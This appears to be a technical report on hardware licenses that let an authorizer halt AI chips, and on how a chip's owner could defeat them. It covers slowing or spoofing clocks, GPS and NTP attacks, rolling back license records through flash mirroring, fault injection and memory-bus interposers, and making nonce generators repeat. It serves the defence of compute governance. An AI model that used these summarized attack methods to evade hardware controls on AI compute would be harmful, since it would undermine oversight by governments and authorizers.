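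The danger depends on what the site protects. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a million MB, so stealing it at 100 MB a week would take 192 years. But 100 MB can hold about 50,000 pages of plain text, enough for training methods, source code or intelligence reports, and a 256-bit encryption key fits into two nonces.

An insider who swapped nonces for secrets would leave evidence, because the authorizer's replies wouldn't match what the blocks had produced, and those blocks would stop. The insider could hide the swap by using a few faulty or spare chips. A more serious possibility is that someone tampered with the chips during design or manufacture so that the blocks produce encrypted secrets instead of random numbers. Everything would then work normally, while the site sent those secrets to an authorizer that might be a foreign government or might share its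 files with one.

Cryptographers have a partial remedy, based on a method for flipping a coin over the telephone that Manuel Blum published in 1981. Each block would choose a random number but at first reveal only a fingerprint of it, from which nobody can work out the number. The site would then send back its own random number. The block would reveal its number, the site would check it against the fingerprint, and both would combine the two numbers to form the nonce. The block can't hide a message in the nonce because it chose its number before seeing the site's. The site's number is also fixed before the block reveals its own, so the owner can't make the block repeat an old nonce.

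Petrie's designs don't include this exchange. It would need extra circuitry in every block, and a corrupted chip could still leak a few bits by failing to respond at chosen moments. But the exchange would let a site's security officer approve the outgoing file without trusting the chip's random number generator.

The alternative block with a stored count avoids the leak more simply because the site doesn't have to send nonces that the authorizer can predict. However, it requires write-once memory.

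### A power cut on a Tuesday

Suppose the site loses power on a Tuesday, the day after the courier's visit, and its generators fail.

With numbered licenses, a power cut makes each chip lose the six days left on its current license. If a spare is in storage, the chip loads it at start-up and resumes work as soon as the power returns. The site then loses 10,000 licenses but almost no computing time. With three spares for each chip, the site could recover from three such cuts before the next Monday.

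With random nonces, all 10,000 chips restart with an allowance of zero. The requests that left on Monday are useless, assuming that a power cut erases the blocks' old nonces, as it does everything else in the design. New requests wait six days for the courier and the replies arrive a week later, so the site is idle for 13 days. Depending on when the power fails, the wait lasts between 7 and 14 days, or 10.5 on average, and another cut before the replies arrive restarts it.

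Ordinary repairs may cause more trouble than blackouts. Technicians switch servers off to replace faulty parts, and each chip inside then needs its own round trip to get a new license. If every chip loses power once in six months, about 5 percent of the site's chips will be waiting for a license at any given time. If every chip loses power once a month, about a quarter will be waiting.

| | Numbered licenses, three spares per chip | Random nonces, 14-day ceiling |
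|---|---|---|
| Data carried in each week | About 2 MB | About 400 MB |
| Data carried out each week | None, or about 3 MB with proof of use | About 100 MB |
| After a power cut | Each chip uses one spare and restarts | All chips halt for 7 to 14 days |
| After one missed courier visit | Each chip uses one spare | The old allowance runs out as the next courier arrives |
| Longest running time after a refusal | 28 days | 14 days |

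The random-nonce design is better protected against physical attack than numbered licenses, but it is unsuitable for this site without some help. Numbered licenses suit the site much better, although the spare licenses that make them convenient also double how long the chips can run after a renewal is refused. That isn't alarming with 10,000 H100s, but an isolated site with 100,000 could nearly finish a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation run in 28 days.

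### Compromises and their costs

**Longer licenses for inspected sites.** An authorizer could give an isolated site 90-day licenses if it lets inspectors in every month. The site would then need fewer deliveries, and a late courier wouldn't matter. But the authorizer couldn't cut off the chips as quickly, because an owner who barred the inspectors just after a renewal could keep using them for another 90 days. North Korea set a precedent for such a refusal when it expelled international nuclear inspectors at the end of December 2002. It restarted its reactor about two months later.

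The site could keep an emergency reserve of numbered licenses in a sealed safe for use after a power cut. A broken seal would show the next inspector that someone had used them, but it wouldn't stop an owner who no longer cared about being caught. Every license in the safe therefore adds to residual use.

A reserve of spare licenses would be safer if the authorizer encrypted them before delivery and kept the decryption key. After a power cut, the site would ask for the key, and an official could read it out over the telephone, since a 128-bit key is only 32 hexadecimal characters long. That key would unlock all 10,000 licenses, and the authorizer could still refuse to give it. The site would need some way to receive a call, and the reserve would be useless if the failure were at the authorizer's own office. This method also works only with licenses that the authorizer can sign in advance.

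The authorizer could install a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant computer of the kind banks use to protect their cryptographic keys, and let it sign licenses on the site. No nonces would then have to leave the site, and the courier would bring only a small weekly message allowing the device to keep signing. After a power cut, the device would have to sign about 6.25 million licenses, one for each block, which would take about ten minutes at 10,000 a second.

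Keeping a box with a signing key in the owner's building would make the random-nonce design practical at an isolated site, but an attacker could then target that one box instead of having to defeat hundreds of blocks in every chip. Petrie recommends keeping the authorizer's keys in hardware security modules under strict physical controls, which an owner's building doesn't offer.

Petrie also suggests separate keys for different batches of chips, so that a stolen key would unlock only one batch. This would help less than it seems to for disconnected use, because chips from the same batch could end up at dozens of sites. The main block design builds the public key into the chip's circuitry, so the manufacturer must choose the key before making the chips, when it may not know where they will go. A key stolen from one sealed device would unlock every chip in the batch, because the blocks have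 no way to identify the chip they are in.

Splitting the key between independent parties, as Petrie proposes, would reduce this risk. A site might have two devices, each holding part of the key and sealed by a different government. Chips would accept only signatures that both devices had helped to make. The attacker would then have to open both devices, and either government could stop renewals by withholding its weekly message.

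A **resident inspector** living near the site could deliver licenses by hand, guard the sealed device and report within hours if the owner interfered with it. Arms control provides a good precedent. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors lived outside a plant in Utah. They checked what came out of the gate but didn't have free access to the factory. An inspector of chip licenses could also work at the gate, but would see much less there, because a forbidden training run doesn't require moving anything large out of the building.

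A resident inspector is expensive and can be bribed, threatened or expelled. Security clearance may be the largest obstacle. A US authorizer could probably find a cleared official for an American defense site, but no government is likely to let a rival's inspector near the computers that hold its intelligence. The sites with the strongest case for an exception are therefore the ones where a foreign authorizer would find it hardest to check how the chips are used.

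For the example site, numbered licenses with a small locked reserve seem the best choice. They need almost no outgoing data and let the site recover from a power cut within hours, while the authorizer keeps control of most of the spares. This depends on the chip's stored record of used licenses being hard to reset.

### When a renewal counts as an export

A courier who carries chip licenses out of the United States may need permission for the licenses as well as the chips. In December 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a paragraph to section 734.19 of its export rules about software keys that allow the use of hardware or renew an existing license to use it. According to the text BIS published, these keys have the same export classification as the hardware and need authorization if the hardware does.

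The notice in the Federal Register (2024) adds that a key for hardware belongs in the matching software category. Under the notice, an export license for the hardware also covers the key until the license expires, unless the license says otherwise. Export licenses usually last four years, so a chip with a five-year working life could need a new export license just to receive its renewals in the final year.

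The rule matters most when a customer's status changes. Suppose a foreign company buys chips that need no export license, and a year later the US government adds the company to the Entity List, which restricts sales to named foreign organizations. The next renewal key then needs authorization even though the first one didn't. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warned companies about this case and advised them to check how they supply keys. A US manufacturer that issued chip licenses would have to stop renewing that customer's licenses unless BIS approved, so part of the legal basis for refusing a renewal already exists.

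BIS excludes keys that unlock dormant functions, such as an extra feature on a machine that already works. A license that starts a halted chip doesn't look like that kind of key. This is less clear for a chip that still runs at 1 percent of its speed after its license expires, because the owner could argue that the chip already works and the license only adds performance. BIS doesn't appear to have ruled on either type of AI chip license.

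The rule can't recall licenses already abroad, so an isolated site with a stock of numbered licenses could keep running its chips after its owner was added to the Entity List.

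## Measurements of clocks and time signals a chip could rely on

An expiring license works only if the chip can determine the date, and every time source the chip could use is either in the owner's building or reaches the chip through the owner's cables.

A chip needs a starting date and a way to measure the time since then. A signed message can supply the date. To measure the time, the chip needs an oscillator, which vibrates at a steady rate, and a counter that adds up the vibrations.

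### Honest drift and deliberate slowing

Clocks drift, but not by enough to matter here. A quartz crystal that is wrong by 50 parts per million (ppm) loses or gains this much in 30 days:

0.00005 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 130 seconds

No authorizer would care about two minutes. A clock that someone has slowed on purpose is another matter. If it runs slow by a fraction s, a license for a period T lasts T ÷ (1 − s), so the owner gains

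extra time = T × s ÷ (1 − s).

| Clock runs slow by | Extra time on a 7-day license | On a 30-day license | On a 90-day license |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ppm | 30 seconds | 130 seconds | 6.5 minutes |
| 1% | 1.7 hours | 7.3 hours | 22 hours |
| 10% | 19 hours | 3.3 days | 10 days |
| 32.5% | 3.4 days | 14 days | 43 days |

100,000 H100s can complete about 11 percent of a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation training run in an extra 3.3 days, and 0.005 percent in the extra 130 seconds.

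The extra time an owner gains from a slow clock is proportional to the license's length, so shorter licenses reduce it. They don't help if the owner can stop the clock or set it back, because then even a one-day license never ends. A fast clock makes licenses end early, which doesn't help the owner but might help a saboteur.

### Why a cycle count is harder to cheat

Processors usually set their working speed by multiplying a slower reference signal. A chip might multiply a 100 MHz reference by 17 to run at 1.7 GHz, and use the same reference to count off the 30 calendar days of its license. If the owner slows the reference to 90 MHz, the chip takes 33.3 days to count 30. It also slows to 1.53 GHz, so it does no more work in total, but it runs past its expiry date. If the owner can also raise the multiplier to 19, the chip returns to 1.71 GHz and does 33 days' work on a 30-day license.

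Neither change helps against a license that counts cycles, because the count doesn't depend on how long each cycle takes. The owner would have to make the counter miss cycles, which means tampering with the counter inside the chip and not just the signal that feeds it.

### Oscillators, crystals and batteries

A designer can build an oscillator from ordinary circuitry on the chip, where the owner can't replace it without opening the chip. Such oscillators are typically accurate to only about 1 percent, and their speed varies with temperature and supply voltage, both of which the owner controls. Without tampering, an error of 1 percent would still be acceptable for a monthly license.

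Quartz crystals are far more accurate, but a crystal is usually a separate part on the circuit board, where a technician can reach it. *SoK*, a survey of clock security by Nasrullah and Anwar (2025), describes an experiment in which researchers changed a crystal's frequency by shining a laser on it. The researchers were trying to extract cryptographic keys, and Nasrullah and Anwar extrapolate that the same method could distort a clock without leaving a digital trace. The laser works by heating the crystal, and temperature normally changes a crystal's frequency by tens or hundreds of ppm. That could disrupt an industrial controller, but it would add only minutes to a license.

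The survey also reports that cheap crystals can drift by several minutes a day, much more than the tens of ppm that manufacturers usually specify. Even so, a drift of three minutes a day adds up to only an hour and a half in a month.

Neither kind of oscillator runs without power. Most computers also have a battery-backed clock, which keeps running when the computer is off and can last for years on a coin cell, but on an ordinary computer the administrator can set it to any date. The clock described in the flexHEG memo would sit behind the tamper-detection system, which should prevent that, but someone would eventually have to replace the battery.

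A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most modern servers, has a clock that the owner can move forward but not back. The TPM can also sign the clock's readings. But the owner can configure the clock to run up to 32.5 percent fast or slow, according to *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025). At the slow extreme, a 30-day license lasts 44 days. The clock also stops when the TPM has no power, so it measures how long the machine has been on. This makes it better suited to a license for a set amount of running time than to one with an end date.

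### What is public about clocks on AI chips

Very little information about the clocks in AI chips is public. Petrie says only that the chips "likely" have several hardware clocks. Nvidia's programming manual for its GPUs describes a counter of processor cycles and a separate timer that counts in nanoseconds. Programmers use both to measure how fast their code runs. The manual doesn't say that the timer keeps calendar time or is protected from the chip's owner, and it says the timer's behavior may change in future chips. Nvidia's management software lets administrators change the processor's clock speed.

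No public document appears to describe a clock on a current AI accelerator that keeps running without power and that the owner can't adjust. A manufacturer could include one without disclosing it, but would have little commercial reason to do so. The server around the chip usually has a battery-backed clock and a TPM, and both belong to the owner.

### What comparing clocks adds

A chip with two clocks can check one against the other. For example, it could compare an external crystal with an on-chip oscillator that is accurate to 1 percent, and halt if the two differ by more than 1 percent. An owner could then slow the crystal by at most about 2 percent without stopping the chip, which would add about 15 hours to a 30-day license. Without the check, slowing the crystal by 10 percent would add 3.3 days.

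A chip could detect quite small changes in the rate of one counter by comparing it with another. Bettinger and colleagues fixed the speed of one processor core and counted how many additions it made while the processor's main time counter advanced by 15 million, which takes about five milliseconds. Over 10,000 runs, all but two of the counts fell within a range of 10 out of about 632,000, or 16 ppm.

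Comparing two counters won't reveal a slowdown if both get their signal from the same crystal, because they will slow down together and still agree. The comparison is useful only if the clocks have separate sources that the owner can't shift by the same means. Even then, clocks that agree can both have the wrong date. If two accurate clocks lose power for a year, they will still agree when the power returns, but both will be a year behind.

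A chip could also compare elapsed time with the number of cycles it has run. If its top speed is 2 GHz and it records more than 2 billion cycles per second of clock time, the clock must be slow. This check is crude because a chip that normally runs at 1.7 GHz could have a clock 15 percent slow without exceeding that limit. A clock that slow would add about five days to a 30-day license.

### Satellite time

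Navigation satellites carry atomic clocks, and a receiver can get the time from them to within a fraction of a microsecond. After a power cut, it can usually recover the date within minutes without a battery or network connection, which seems ideal for an isolated site.

The ordinary civilian GPS signal is weak and carries no signature. According to Nasrullah and Anwar, Tippenhauer and colleagues showed that an attacker with a single antenna can mislead a receiver by replaying genuine signals with a delay, if the false signal is the stronger one. In 2013, a team from the University of Texas used false GPS signals to push a yacht off course, with its owner's permission, and the ship's instruments raised no alarm. A receiver works out its position from the timing of the signals, so an attacker who controls either the position or the timing can control both.

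A chip's owner could fake GPS signals more easily than either team. GPS signals barely reach the inside of a large building, so a data center would need an antenna on the roof and a cable down to the chips. Nasrullah and Anwar note that someone with physical access could disconnect the antenna and attach an inexpensive signal generator in its place.

Europe's Galileo satellites have offered signed navigation messages as a regular service since July 2025. The signatures prevent an attacker from forging a message, but a recording of last month's signal still has valid signatures. To reject the recording, the receiver must already have the approximate time.

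### Time from the internet

Most connected computers set their clocks with the Network Time Protocol (NTP). The computer requests the time from a server and corrects for the delay by assuming that the request and the reply took equally long. The result is usually accurate to within milliseconds, and after a power cut the computer requests the time again.

*Attacking the Network Time Protocol* (Malhotra, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) reports 2015 tests of how far an attacker could shift the clock of a computer whose NTP messages were not authenticated. NTP has optional authentication, but hardly anyone used it. The US standards agency NIST gave out keys for its servers only to users who registered each year by mail or fax.

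The team tested two versions of the standard NTP program in the laboratory. As a safeguard, the program exits if a server tries to change the clock by more than 1,000 seconds, or about 16 minutes. The researchers calculated that an attacker who stayed below this limit would need at least 114 days to shift a clock by a year. However, many operating systems let the program accept a change of any size when it first starts. After a restart, both versions accepted a single jump of ten years, forward or back.

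An owner could prolong a license by holding the clock still, without making it jump ten years. The newer of the two versions could accept a large correction every five minutes, and the owner could use each one to move the clock back five minutes. The safeguard wouldn't prevent this, because five minutes is well within the 16-minute limit.

The attackers in the study first had to get between the computer and its time server, for example by diverting internet traffic, but a chip's owner is already in that position. Most later work on protecting NTP from outsiders therefore doesn't help an authorizer much.

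Honest owners could lose the use of their chips if someone else moved the date forward. *The Impact of DNS Insecurity on Time* (2020) found that remote attackers could shift clocks by corrupting the internet's address system, even on computers that used Chronos, a hardened form of NTP. Clocks can also be wrong by accident. Malhotra and colleagues recount that the clocks on two of the US Navy's public time servers jumped back about 12 years in November 2012, which caused failures in routers, office telephone exchanges and login servers.

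### Signed time and fresh requests

A signature on the time isn't enough by itself. Malhotra and Goldberg (2016), in *Attacking NTP's Authenticated Broadcast Mode*, found that an attacker could replay genuine signed broadcasts and keep a computer stuck at one moment indefinitely. As with licenses, the remedy is a nonce, which shows that the server wrote its reply after the request. A chip that waits no more than 60 seconds for an answer therefore gets a date that is at most 60 seconds old, however much the owner delays the messages. (The chip has to time the 60 seconds itself, so this assumes the owner can't stop its counter.)

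Network Time Security (NTS), a secure version of NTP that became an internet standard in 2020, ties each reply to its request in this way. But to agree on keys with the server, a computer must first open the same kind of secure connection a web browser uses, which involves checking the dates on a certificate. Chromium's *Sane time*, a design note for the software behind the Chrome browser, points out that a browser can't depend on a secure connection to get the time if it needs the right time to make the connection. A chip could avoid this problem by permanently storing the server's public key with no expiry date.

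Google published another protocol, Roughtime, in 2016. The server signs the time together with the client's nonce. The client can query several servers in a chain, and a server that gives a false time leaves signed evidence of it. Roughtime aims for accuracy within seconds, which is ample for a license.

The authorizer could also supply the time itself by putting the current date in each challenge-response license. The chip already has the authorizer's public key and already sends a nonce, so this needs no extra messages. At an air-gapped site with a weekly courier, the reply would be up to a week old, and the chip would have to count the days it had waited.

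All these signed sources give the chip the right date only if the owner passes the message on, and an owner whose renewal has been refused will stop doing so. Nasrullah and Anwar list dropped messages among the simplest attacks on a network clock, because the computer then has only its own clock. The designer could make the chip halt unless it receives a fresh signed date every seven days. But if the chip can measure time only while it has power, the owner in effect gets seven days of running time rather than seven calendar days.

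The table summarizes the sources. The errors in the second column assume that nobody interferes.

| Time source | Honest error | Who can shift it | After a power cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip oscillator | About 7 hours in 30 days | Owner, within limits, through temperature or voltage | Starts again from zero |
| Quartz crystal | About 2 minutes in 30 days | Owner with access to the circuit board | Starts again from zero |
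| Battery-backed clock | About 2 minutes in 30 days | Administrator, unless the design prevents it | Keeps running until the battery dies |
| TPM clock | Varies with the TPM | Owner, by up to 32.5 percent | Continues from about where it stopped |
| GPS | Under a microsecond | Owner, or a nearby attacker with a transmitter | Finds the date again from the satellites |
| NTP without authentication | Milliseconds | Anyone who controls the connection | Asks again |
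| NTS or Roughtime | Milliseconds or seconds | Time server; the owner can only delay or block | Asks again |
| Date signed by the authorizer | As long as the reply takes | Authorizer; the owner can only delay or block | Asks again |

### Experiments on trusted time in processors

Cloud computing researchers have a similar problem. Intel's SGX technology gives a program a protected area, called an enclave, that even the computer's operating system can't read or alter. But the processor's time counter is outside the enclave. Intel supplied a trusted time function for enclaves but deprecated it in 2020.

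Triad, a 2023 design, tries to solve this with a group of enclaves that share the time among themselves and sometimes request it from an outside time server. Its inventors didn't release their code, so Bettinger and colleagues wrote their own version and attacked it. They ran three enclaves and a time server on one 32-core machine. The attacker controlled one enclave's operating system but couldn't read or forge the encrypted messages.

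To calibrate its clock, an enclave requests a reply from the time server after a one-second wait and counts the processor's ticks while it waits. The attacker delayed those replies by a tenth of a second. The enclave then counted 1.1 seconds' worth of ticks as one second, so its clock lost 91 milliseconds every second. A 30-day license would last 33 days on that clock. With a different delay, the clock gained 113 milliseconds every second, and the two honest enclaves repeatedly jumped ahead with it because Triad adopts the latest time it receives.

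Without an attack, the clocks were wrong by 110 to 210 ppm, which is at most nine minutes in 30 days.

A second paper, *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025), presents a replacement for Triad. The enclaves calibrate against the time server over a longer period, and they check one another's clocks but never adopt each other's time. An enclave can give out the time only if enough of the others agree with it, and it has to repeat the check at least every second or two. In a test with three enclaves and one attacker, the attacked clock stayed within 130 microseconds of the right time, while under Triad it lost 93 milliseconds a second. The attack also made the enclave unavailable 40 percent of the time, so an attacker would have to accept that downtime to gain even a tiny error.

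This is a large improvement, but the design requires honest operating systems on more than half the machines. That is a fair assumption for a cloud service with many independent customers. In a data center with 10,000 licensed chips, one owner controls every machine and the connection to the time server, so comparing chips with one another would help only if some of them belonged to someone else.

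Bettinger and colleagues describe how newer processor features, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, stop the software that manages virtual machines from secretly changing the time counter a protected virtual machine reads. A manufacturer can therefore keep a counter out of reach of software. But these features don't protect the crystal on the circuit board, and flaws in the protected software can undo the benefit. Nasrullah and Anwar count 22 known vulnerabilities between 2018 and 2023 in the protected environment of Nvidia's Tegra, a family of chips for mobile and embedded devices, and classify 17 of them as critical.

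### Wrong clocks in ordinary use

Clocks are also often wrong when nobody is attacking them. *Where the Wild Warnings Are* (Acer, Stark and colleagues, 2017) examined 361 million reports that Chrome users volunteered from April 2016 to March 2017 after the browser warned them about a website's certificate. The researchers attributed a warning to the user's clock if the certificate was valid by the date on Google's server.

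A wrong clock was a cause of 33.5 percent of the reports from Windows computers, 8.7 percent of those from Macs and 1.7 percent of those from Chromebooks. Across all systems, the clock was more than a day slow in 6.7 percent of reports and more than a day fast in 0.05 percent. These are shares of warnings, and a computer with a wrong clock produces warnings all day, so the share of Windows computers with this problem must have been far below a third.

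The researchers weren't sure why so many clocks were slow. They suggested dying batteries, malicious software, and users who set their clocks back to get around software licenses or cheat in games. Complete resets to the factory date can't explain many of the cases, because they usually leave a clock years behind, and 99.8 percent of the clocks that were wrong by more than a day were within three months of the right date.

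In September 2016, certificate errors on Windows rose sharply after Google introduced new certificates at short notice, because computers whose clocks were behind treated them as not yet valid. An authorizer could avoid this problem by backdating the start of each license by a few days. This wouldn't weaken security, because only the end date limits the owner.

### Consoles with dead clock batteries

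Sony's PlayStation 4 shows what can happen when a device depends on a clock that its owner can't set. In 2021, a user bought a PS4 Slim, removed the battery for its internal clock and found that it would no longer run any game offline, even from a disc, according to VGC's *User ‘proves’ once PS4’s internal CMOS battery dies*. Destructoid's *Sony fixed the looming PS4 CMOS battery issue* quotes the developer Lance McDonald as explaining that the console records the date on which a player wins each "trophy" in a game, and that it relied on a hidden clock to stop players from faking those dates.

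VGC reports that a new battery and one connection to Sony's network fixed the problem. This fix would not have worked if Sony had closed the network, and more than 115 million consoles would eventually have needed it. According to VGC's *PS4’s latest system update reportedly stops it losing functionality*, a user with a dead battery found that games ran again after a firmware update, although new trophies had no dates. Sony's notes for the update didn't mention the change.

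The issue returned in 2026, when users noticed a 30-day timer on newly bought games. VGC's *PlayStation has seemingly added a 30-day DRM check* describes a test of four games on a PlayStation 5 with its clock battery removed. An older purchase and a game on disc still ran, but two new purchases didn't, and the console reported that it couldn't reach the server to verify the license. The test shows only that the console wouldn't run the new purchases when it had lost the date, though VGC treats it as a simulation of the 30 days running out.

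Sony replied that a single online check after purchase is enough, according to The Shortcut's *Sony has addressed the PS5’s controversial Xbox One-like DRM feature*. Maruccia notes in *Sony's latest PlayStation DRM policy is causing widespread confusion* that this doesn't explain the timer. One user theorizes that each game starts with a 30-day license, which the console exchanges for a permanent one after the 14-day refund period.

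A chip with a calendar license would have to halt when its battery died, as the PlayStation did, because otherwise removing the battery would be the easiest way to cheat. The chip should start again once it receives a signed date in reply to a nonce. If 1 percent of batteries failed each year, an owner with 10,000 chips would have to restart about two chips a week this way.

### Certificates that expired without stopping anything

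PC makers chose to let machines keep starting after their security certificates expire. On most PCs, many of the Secure Boot checks depend on certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011 and that expired in June and October 2026. Microsoft told customers beforehand that PCs without the replacement certificates would still start and receive ordinary Windows updates, but would miss new protections for the start-up process.

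They can still start because PC firmware generally doesn't check the dates. EDK II, the open-source code that many manufacturers base their firmware on, deliberately switches off the time check when it verifies a signature. This is sensible for a PC, because its clock may be wrong at start-up and its owner wouldn't want a flat coin cell to stop it from working. Manufacturers can change the code, so some PCs may behave differently.

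An end date in a signed chip license has no effect unless the firmware checks it. If a manufacturer reused ordinary start-up code for its license check, the chip could verify every signature correctly and still accept a license that expired years ago. An auditor would have to test the chip with an expired license, not just read the license format.

### Designs that need no clock

Because they count cycles or operations, Petrie's numbered licenses and embedded blocks avoid all these problems, but neither can guarantee that a chip stops by a certain date.

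Adding dates to the licenses wouldn't change this. A chip with no clock can compare the signed dates on two licenses and reject the older one, but serial numbers would work just as well for that.

The operating license and the update rule in the flexible-guarantee proposal depend on a clock, so their designers have to protect it, power it and decide what happens when the battery runs out.

For smuggled chips, the clock isn't worth this trouble, since a smuggler gains no computing by waiting. There is a stronger reason for using a clock in a treaty with a fixed stopping date, but a small allowance of running time works almost as well. If a chip can never hold more than seven days of running time, a chip in continuous use stops within a week of being refused a renewal. Only a chip that has sat idle can run after that, for at most seven days in total.

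## Laboratory attacks on stored license records

A chip that counts licenses or running time needs a reliable memory instead of a clock, and that memory is in the owner's building. If the owner can return it to an earlier state, the chip may accept a used license again or recover an allowance it has already used up. Researchers have defeated comparable protections in phones and PCs with less than $200 of equipment. No AI chip on sale is known to keep a license record, which may explain why nobody appears to have published such an attack on one.

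### Why a signature doesn't stop a rollback

Suppose a chip keeps its record in ordinary flash memory and signs it. On Monday, the record lists 7 as the highest license used. On Tuesday, the chip loads license 8, then writes and signs a new record. The owner then replaces the new record with a copy of Monday's. The signature is still valid because the chip made it, so the chip accepts license 8 a second time.

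A signature proves who wrote a record and that nobody has changed it since, but an old record passes both tests. Encryption doesn't help either, because the owner can copy a record without being able to read it. Petrie also says in the firmware paper that signing the license record would prevent simple edits but not replays. The chip has to compare the record with something the owner can't restore, such as a write-once fuse, a counter in another device or a fresh message from the authorizer.

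An owner could attack four different parts of the system:

| Target | What the owner would try to do | What the owner would gain |
|---|---|---|
| List of used licenses | Restore an older list | Used licenses work again |
| Remaining allowance | Restore a higher balance | One license lasts indefinitely |
| Firmware version | Install an old release with a known flaw | Possibly no license check at all |
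| Random number generator | Make it repeat an earlier nonce | An old reply works again |

Petrie's firmware design does not save an allowance, but an owner could attack the list and the firmware version. The embedded blocks with random nonces keep no record, so an owner would attack the random number generator instead.

### Copying a phone's memory

In early 2016, the FBI couldn't unlock an iPhone 5c recovered from a terrorist suspect. The phone imposed longer and longer waits after several wrong passcodes and could be set to erase its data after ten. Outside experts suggested copying the phone's flash memory and restoring it after every few guesses to reset the count of wrong guesses. James Comey, then the FBI's director, said that this method "doesn't work."

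In *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring* (2016), Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge showed that restoring an earlier copy of the phone's memory allowed six more passcode guesses. He reports spending less than $100 on parts. Each cycle took about 90 seconds, so trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would take at most 40 hours, or 20 hours with several copies of the memory prepared in advance.

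The attack required taking the phone apart and removing a memory chip that Apple had glued down, which risked destroying both the chip and the circuit board. A simple copy of the memory failed at first because it left out hidden areas that the phone used. Skorobogatov thought most of Apple's defenses relied on obscurity.

Wear provided some protection, because flash memory survives only a few thousand rewrites. Finding a four-digit code took at most 1,667 rewrites, but a six-digit code would have taken over 160,000. That would probably have ruined the original chip, although an attacker with spare copies could have finished in about three months.

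Memory wear wouldn't stop a chip owner from repeatedly restoring an old license record. The owner needs only one restoration per license, while a phone thief needs one for every six passcode guesses. With the 6.8-day licenses in the firmware design, that is about 270 restorations in five years. Someone would have to modify each circuit board once, but the owner could probably automate the restorations after that. Petrie's design calls for write-once memory for this reason, and Apple has since moved the passcode count in newer phones to a dedicated security component.

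### Faults in a security processor

A more careful designer would let only a security processor write the record and encrypt it with a key that never leaves the processor. AMD does this in many PCs. A small processor inside the CPU runs a firmware TPM, which does the job of a separate TPM chip in software. The firmware TPM stores its data on the motherboard's flash chip, protected by keys that the processor derives from a secret unique to each CPU.

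In *faulTPM*, Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023) extracted that secret through fault injection, by disturbing the processor's power supply at start-up. They needed physical access to the motherboard and less than $200 of equipment. The attack worked on all three systems they list, a laptop and two desktops. With practice, they could complete it on a new device in two to three hours and repeat it on the same device in about 15 minutes.

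The team used the stolen secret to decrypt a disk. An attacker with the same secret can also change the TPM's stored data, which can include monotonic counters. The attacker could presumably set a counter back, but the paper doesn't report a test of this.

AMD couldn't fix the flaw with an update, because the remedy requires changing the hardware or its permanent start-up program. Intel's own security processor already had circuits that detect such faults. Jacob and colleagues generally recommend a separate TPM chip, since they knew of no attack that had extracted the entire contents of one.

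Every CPU has its own secret, so an attacker must repeat the work on each one. At two and a half hours each, 10,000 devices would take 25,000 hours. Only about 30 minutes of each attack needed a person's attention, so the labor would come to about 5,000 hours, which ten technicians could supply in about three months. The team believed it could automate even those 30 minutes of work. If an AI chip's record depended on a single security processor with a similar weakness, having to attack each chip separately would slow a smuggler down but not make the attack impractical.

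### Attacks on the memory bus

Cloud companies offer protected programs, such as the enclaves described earlier, whose memory the processor encrypts. In September and October 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks that used an interposer, a small circuit board between a server's memory module and its slot.

Battering RAM, developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, is the attack closest to a license rollback. It uses a device that costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, and works on servers with DDR4, the older of the two common types of server memory. The researchers say the attack allows "corruption or replay of encrypted memory" (The Hacker News, 2025). A protected program that kept its license count in such memory could therefore read an old count without detecting the change.

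WireTap, which also works on DDR4 memory, steals the key that a processor uses to sign attestations. The attack took under 45 minutes and used less than $1,000 of hardware, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

A month later, *TEE.fail* extended this to DDR5, the newer type of memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built their interposer from second-hand parts for under $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. According to Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the attacker must also take over the core of the server's operating system, after which the attack takes three minutes. An outside thief might find that difficult, but a server's owner already controls the operating system and the memory slots.

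The weakness comes from a deliberate tradeoff between security and memory size. Intel's earlier enclaves for PCs protected up to 512 megabytes of memory and could detect a replay. To encrypt up to a terabyte on servers, Intel dropped the replay protection and adopted a simpler method that gives the same encrypted output whenever the same data is written to the same address. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change this on existing processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes isn't currently realistic.

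AMD plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside what its protection covers (AMD, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025), and Intel (2025) takes the same position. Their customers mostly want protection from a cloud company's software and can rely on the company to guard its own building. A license authorizer, however, would need protection from whoever controls the building.

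### What this meant for Nvidia's attestation

Nvidia's data center GPUs can run in a confidential mode, in which the GPU and a protected program on the CPU encrypt the traffic between them. An outsider can check this setup by verifying a signed statement from the CPU and another from the GPU, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains.

With a stolen Intel key, Chuang and colleagues could forge the CPU's statement. They then presented a genuine GPU statement from a different computer as their own. The outsider's checks passed, although the work ran with no protection.

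The attack didn't extract a key from the GPU or change anything inside it. An authorizer could therefore still trust a statement that an AI chip has used license 8 if the chip signed it with its own key. But the authorizer couldn't safely let the server's CPU keep the license count or trust it to report which GPUs are attached. An owner could present a declared GPU's statement while using an undeclared one.

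Some of the affected services have since started checking that a protected processor is in a known secure building. An authorizer could do the same for chips at an inspected site, but not for smuggled ones.

### Random numbers that repeat

The embedded blocks depend on each nonce being new. Petrie proposes to generate the nonces with ring oscillators, small loops of logic gates whose timing varies unpredictably. In 2009, Theo Markettos and Simon Moore of the University of Cambridge showed that a signal injected into the power supply can make such generators much more predictable. On one secure microcontroller, their attack reduced the possible values of a random number from 2<sup>64</sup>, or about 18 billion billion, to 3,300.

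If an owner could do this to the embedded blocks while renewals were still arriving, they could collect licenses to reuse later. Suppose all the blocks chose from the same 3,300 nonces. Ten renewals of a chip with 1,000 blocks would give the owner 10,000 signed licenses, enough to cover about 95 percent of those nonces. A license works for any block that produces the matching nonce, so the owner would rarely need the authorizer again.

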